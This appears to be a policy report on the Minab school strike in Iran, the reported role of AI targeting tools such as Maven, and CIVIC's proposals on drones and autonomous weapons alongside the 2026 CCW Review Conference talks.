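A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces had used outdated targeting data in the strike, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Officials also told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the strike's planners missed the note, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information.

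American officials confirmed that the US military used AI in the campaign to process intelligence and help analysts identify potential targets, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told a conference that Maven also determined which unit was best placed to strike a target and which munitions that unit might use, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was running inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

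The Pentagon has not publicly explained what part, if any, this software played in the attack on the school. Officials told the *New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the error, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Semafor's sources also blamed people in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was a fixed site it already knew about. This is plausible, but the sources were anonymous and the inquiry behind their accounts is unpublished. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, we still don't know what the software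 had shown that person.

In March, CIVIC and its co-authors wrote that the strike on the school may have resulted from failures to verify the target, including reliance on old intelligence. They did not blame AI, and said its precise role in the campaign remained unclear. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) goes further and argues that AI can amplify existing failures even when it did not create the faulty intelligence. Software that speeds up targeting does make an old error on a target list more dangerous. But haste is a poor explanation for Minab because, as the March brief points out, planners should have had weeks or months to study a target for the opening day.

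In some ways, Minab supports Spink's hopes more than it undermines them. The site had been recognisable as a school since at least 2016, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A radial search that included those listings could have flagged the school without advanced AI, though somebody would still have had to act on the result. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The remaining staff of the Center of Excellence are the best qualified to judge whether that works, but defence officials told The Intercept that the staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

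When US attacks on Iran resumed after a ceasefire, CIVIC again called for investigations of civilian harm and amends for the victims. Central Command had received the findings on Minab in April, an official said in a CNN report carried by KEYT. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, Hegseth's advisers told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Even once released, the report may not establish what AI did. The March brief cites a US military spokesperson as saying that the military may be unable to trace its use of AI in targeting after the fact.

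## What does CIVIC ask of states, and what part has it played in UN and CCW talks?

CIVIC asks governments to change how their armed forces use drones and to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. But most of its recorded work at the United Nations concerns protecting civilians in general.

### Proposals on drones

CIVIC ended its 2025 article on Just Security with five proposals. It doesn't ask for a ban on drones, because it believes that they, unlike cluster munitions, are not inherently indiscriminate. An army can use them lawfully or aim them at civilians.

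CIVIC wants states to agree on shared norms and commitments for using drones within international humanitarian law, which would address the attacks themselves. It does not say whether these should be legally binding or where states should negotiate them. One possible model is the political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which CIVIC supports. States that endorse the declaration promise to restrict the use of such weapons, but it creates no new law. According to the UN Secretary-General's May 2026 report on protecting civilians, some states have issued or revised military policies to put it into practice.

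CIVIC also wants states to set up systems for civilians to report casualties from drone strikes, and to investigate the reports. This would help people who now get neither an explanation nor amends. It would work best where only one force flies drones. In Somalia, where several do, a family may not know which one to complain to. A channel shared by all of them would solve part of the problem, but CIVIC does not propose one, and al-Shabaab would be very unlikely to take part.

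Better visual markings and digital signals would distinguish humanitarian drones from armed ones. Aid organisations would have to fit them to their drones, and armed forces would have to recognise them. This is meant to keep aid moving, because civilians may run from a drone carrying medicine and soldiers may shoot it down. But a fighter can copy a marking or signal, and people will then stop trusting it.

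Each military would train its drone operators in IHL and human rights law. Training could reduce mistakes, such as assuming that any man near the front is a soldier, but it would not stop an operator who attacks civilians deliberately. In the Trends Report, Blomqvist and Omerović add that operators should learn which sanctions apply to violations. That might deter some of them if their commanders enforced the sanctions. The report also recommends strict procedures for verifying that a target is military before a drone strikes it.

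Finally, CIVIC proposes that the international community encourage commercial manufacturers to build safeguards against unlawful use into their products. The main worry is armed groups that convert commercial drones into weapons. A manufacturer could, for example, program its drones not to fly in certain areas. But it cannot program a cheap drone to recognise an unlawful attack, and blocking all drones from a war zone would also block those used by aid workers.

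### Proposals on AI and autonomous weapons

The Trends Report's recommendations on AI are brief. It says states should ensure that their use of military AI complies with international law and does not cause disproportionate harm to civilians. This mostly restates existing law, which is surprising because CIVIC usually asks militaries to reduce lawful harm as well.

CIVIC also says states should subject the design and development of military AI to rigorous auditing and transparency. This would help prevent strikes caused by bad data or faulty software, because an auditor could discover before a war that a system relies on old maps. CIVIC does not say who would carry out the audits or how much the public would see. It also makes no separate recommendation on AI decision-support systems, although the report's summary says they came under particular scrutiny in 2024 because of their reported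 use in Gaza.

To prevent the harms it fears from greater autonomy, CIVIC asks states to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would regulate all autonomous weapons. It also asks for a ban on those that work without human control and oversight and that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. The wording leaves unclear whether a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned. If it must, the ban would add little, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful. If one condition is enough, the ban would also cover a weapon that hits only soldiers but does so without human control.

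The report urges the Security Council and the General Assembly to act on the Secretary-General's call for such a treaty. Most of its recommendations repeat those of the previous edition because, according to CIVIC, there has been a lack of progress and, in many areas, regression.

### The three forums

States have done most of their work on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). In practice, consensus means that any one state can block a decision. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) begins with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, so even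 the passages that states had accepted remained provisional.

Civil society groups can follow this work as observers. In January 2026, the GGE's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, consulted them and other observers online about changes to the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September after three years of work, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

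The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. It held a meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025 and has a separate track on military AI. On that track, resolution 79/239 led to a report by the Secretary-General, A/80/78, which raised concerns about the loss of human oversight, inadequate accountability and the use of AI in densely populated areas. Informal exchanges followed in June 2026, after a further resolution, 80/58. Human Rights Watch's briefing for them, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warned that militaries were bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. The military AI track matters because a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that only advises people, such as Maven.

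The Security Council holds an open debate on protecting civilians every year. The Council can impose binding obligations, but any of its five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto them. In the May 2026 debate, China's representative said that weapons systems must always remain under human control, according to the United Nations' *Calls to Uphold International Law Dominate Security Council Debate on Civilian Protection* (2026). The statement committed China to little, because states have not agreed on what counts as human control. For example, the operators of the Molniya drone that struck Zaporizhzhia chose the area where it would search, and some governments might count that as human control.

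### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. The ICRC had called it a chance to begin negotiations on a new protocol in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

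The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open, but it did not begin treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By his account, Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

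The wording then weakened. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". A draft on Friday proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, though nobody seemed sure what such a protocol was. At about two in the morning, the text before states still included "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

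Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, and says both got what they wanted. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as these two. The decision does not rule out a binding protocol, but either country can still block one.

In 2023 the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by 2026, a date states will now miss. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. According to the ICRC's text of her speech (2026), she said that fighting must stay under human control, whatever weapons or technology armies use.

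### CIVIC's record at the UN

CIVIC's clearest contribution to these discussions is its figure of a 4,000 per cent rise in drone attacks. The Secretary-General's May 2026 report uses it and credits CIVIC's analysis in a footnote. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Edem Wosornu of the UN's humanitarian office repeated the figure to the Security Council that month, but as a rise in "the use of drones", which is broader than the recorded attacks CIVIC had counted.

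Hichem Khadhraoui, CIVIC's executive director, spoke to the Council on 21 May 2024 at Mozambique's invitation. According to CIVIC's *Statement delivered by Mr. Hichem Khadhraoui* (2024), he quoted a Yemeni mother who lived near military bases and had no bunker or warning of attacks. He asked states to endorse the declaration on explosive weapons, stop supplying arms where there was an overriding risk of violations, and write national policies on protecting civilians. He said technology was being weaponised, but none of his proposals dealt with AI or autonomous weapons.

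Two years later CIVIC endorsed a joint statement ahead of the Council's debate. The signatories wrote that systems used in applying force "must remain under clear human responsibility", with transparency and oversight. They also asked states to put AI and data-driven tools under civilian oversight and to assess their effect on human rights. CIVIC's *Joint civil society statement ahead of the 2026 open debate* (2026) lists 19 organisations. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *Joint Civil Society Statement Ahead of the Open Debate* (2026) lists 20, adding the International Rescue Committee.

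The statement does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, although the Review Conference was six months away and Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for such a treaty, also signed. The omission is weak evidence of any signatory's view of a treaty, because the statement covered many subjects, including famine and sexual violence, and twenty organisations had to agree on the whole text.

CIVIC was also a partner in a side event on 20 May 2026 about communities that protect themselves. Participants recommended using evidence that civilians gather, such as photographs and videos of damage, according to Nonviolent Peaceforce's *Centering civilian agency and community-led protection in an era of institutional constraints* (2026). The event was not about AI, but such evidence could help the investigations CIVIC wants into drone strikes.

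Web searches found no CIVIC statement to the GGE, no submission under resolution 79/239 and no confirmation that CIVIC belongs to Stop Killer Robots. CIVIC may still have taken part without leaving a record that is easy to locate.

### How its proposals compare with the campaigners' treaty

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, wants a treaty to "prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems" and to ensure meaningful human control over force, according to its *About Us*. Human Rights Watch helped found the coalition. CIVIC also asks states to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

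Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Red Cross and the UN likewise want bans and restrictions but not a blanket ban. In their joint appeal, they called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line. CIVIC's recommendation includes no such line, so a weapon that attacked only soldiers, under some form of human supervision, might satisfy CIVIC's two tests and still cross the Red Cross and UN line.

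Their reasons also differ somewhat. Stop Killer Robots objects to reducing people to data, whatever the number of casualties. CIVIC's published argument is about danger to civilians and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. In its *Statement on Humanitarian Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Human Rights Watch also makes a practical argument, doubting that these weapons could adequately tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. CIVIC could use that argument without changing the rest of its approach.

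The gap is wider on software that advises people. Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons, wants states to stop using AI to generate targets. It argues that imagined benefits for civilians should not outweigh the harm people have already suffered. CIVIC asks for audits, transparency and oversight, and Lauren Spink hoped, while working there, that AI would reduce casualties. The Secretary-General also sees possible benefits and gives the example of drones that use AI to help clear landmines. But this example does not address Article 36's objection, because finding a mine is very different from proposing a person or a building for attack.

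### Binding limits or practical measures?

One argument for a treaty now is that governments will have more to lose by giving up autonomous weapons once their armies have bought them and trained with them. That may happen soon. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters in August that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield. Al-Monitor (2026), which quoted him, also reported that experts had confirmed no case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

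Law can also outlast a change of government, whereas a ministry can drop its own policy at any time. The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection staff showed how quickly that can happen. But states can also leave treaties, and some have decided to leave the convention that bans anti-personnel mines. The Trends Report says that the production, transfer and use of cluster munitions rose in 2024 despite the convention against them, and that all 314 recorded casualties from these weapons were civilians.

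A military can adopt practical measures immediately, without Russia's agreement. These measures also cover drones flown by people, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not. The man in Kherson who showed a drone operator his grey hair needed an operator who obeyed the law and a commander who enforced it. But the armies most willing to adopt such measures are probably not the ones that hunt civilians with drones.

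The two approaches barely compete in substance, and CIVIC recommends both in the same list, but they can compete in a negotiation. At the Review Conference, Friday's draft referred to measures to strengthen the implementation of existing law and included new rules only "where appropriate". A government that wants no new limits can offer better training and reporting as a substitute, and organisations that ask for those things should expect such governments to use their words in support. CIVIC could guard against this by saying plainly that its practical proposals do not replace a treaty.

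States that want binding rules could now pursue them outside the CCW, as Løvold urges. One route is the General Assembly, which voted in December 2024 to begin formal negotiations on a convention on crimes against humanity. More than 120 countries supported a treaty on autonomous weapons by May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and Russia and the United States could not veto a vote there. If they refused to join, the treaty could still restrain its members and give other governments a standard to cite, but it would not bind two of the armies whose weapons matter most.

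Any such treaty would also need the kind of investigation that CIVIC has promoted since its work on air strikes and artillery. Outsiders cannot tell from a crater whether a person or a program chose the target, and a military can change a weapon's software without changing its appearance. Inspectors would need wreckage, witnesses and the military's own records to show that someone had broken the rules.
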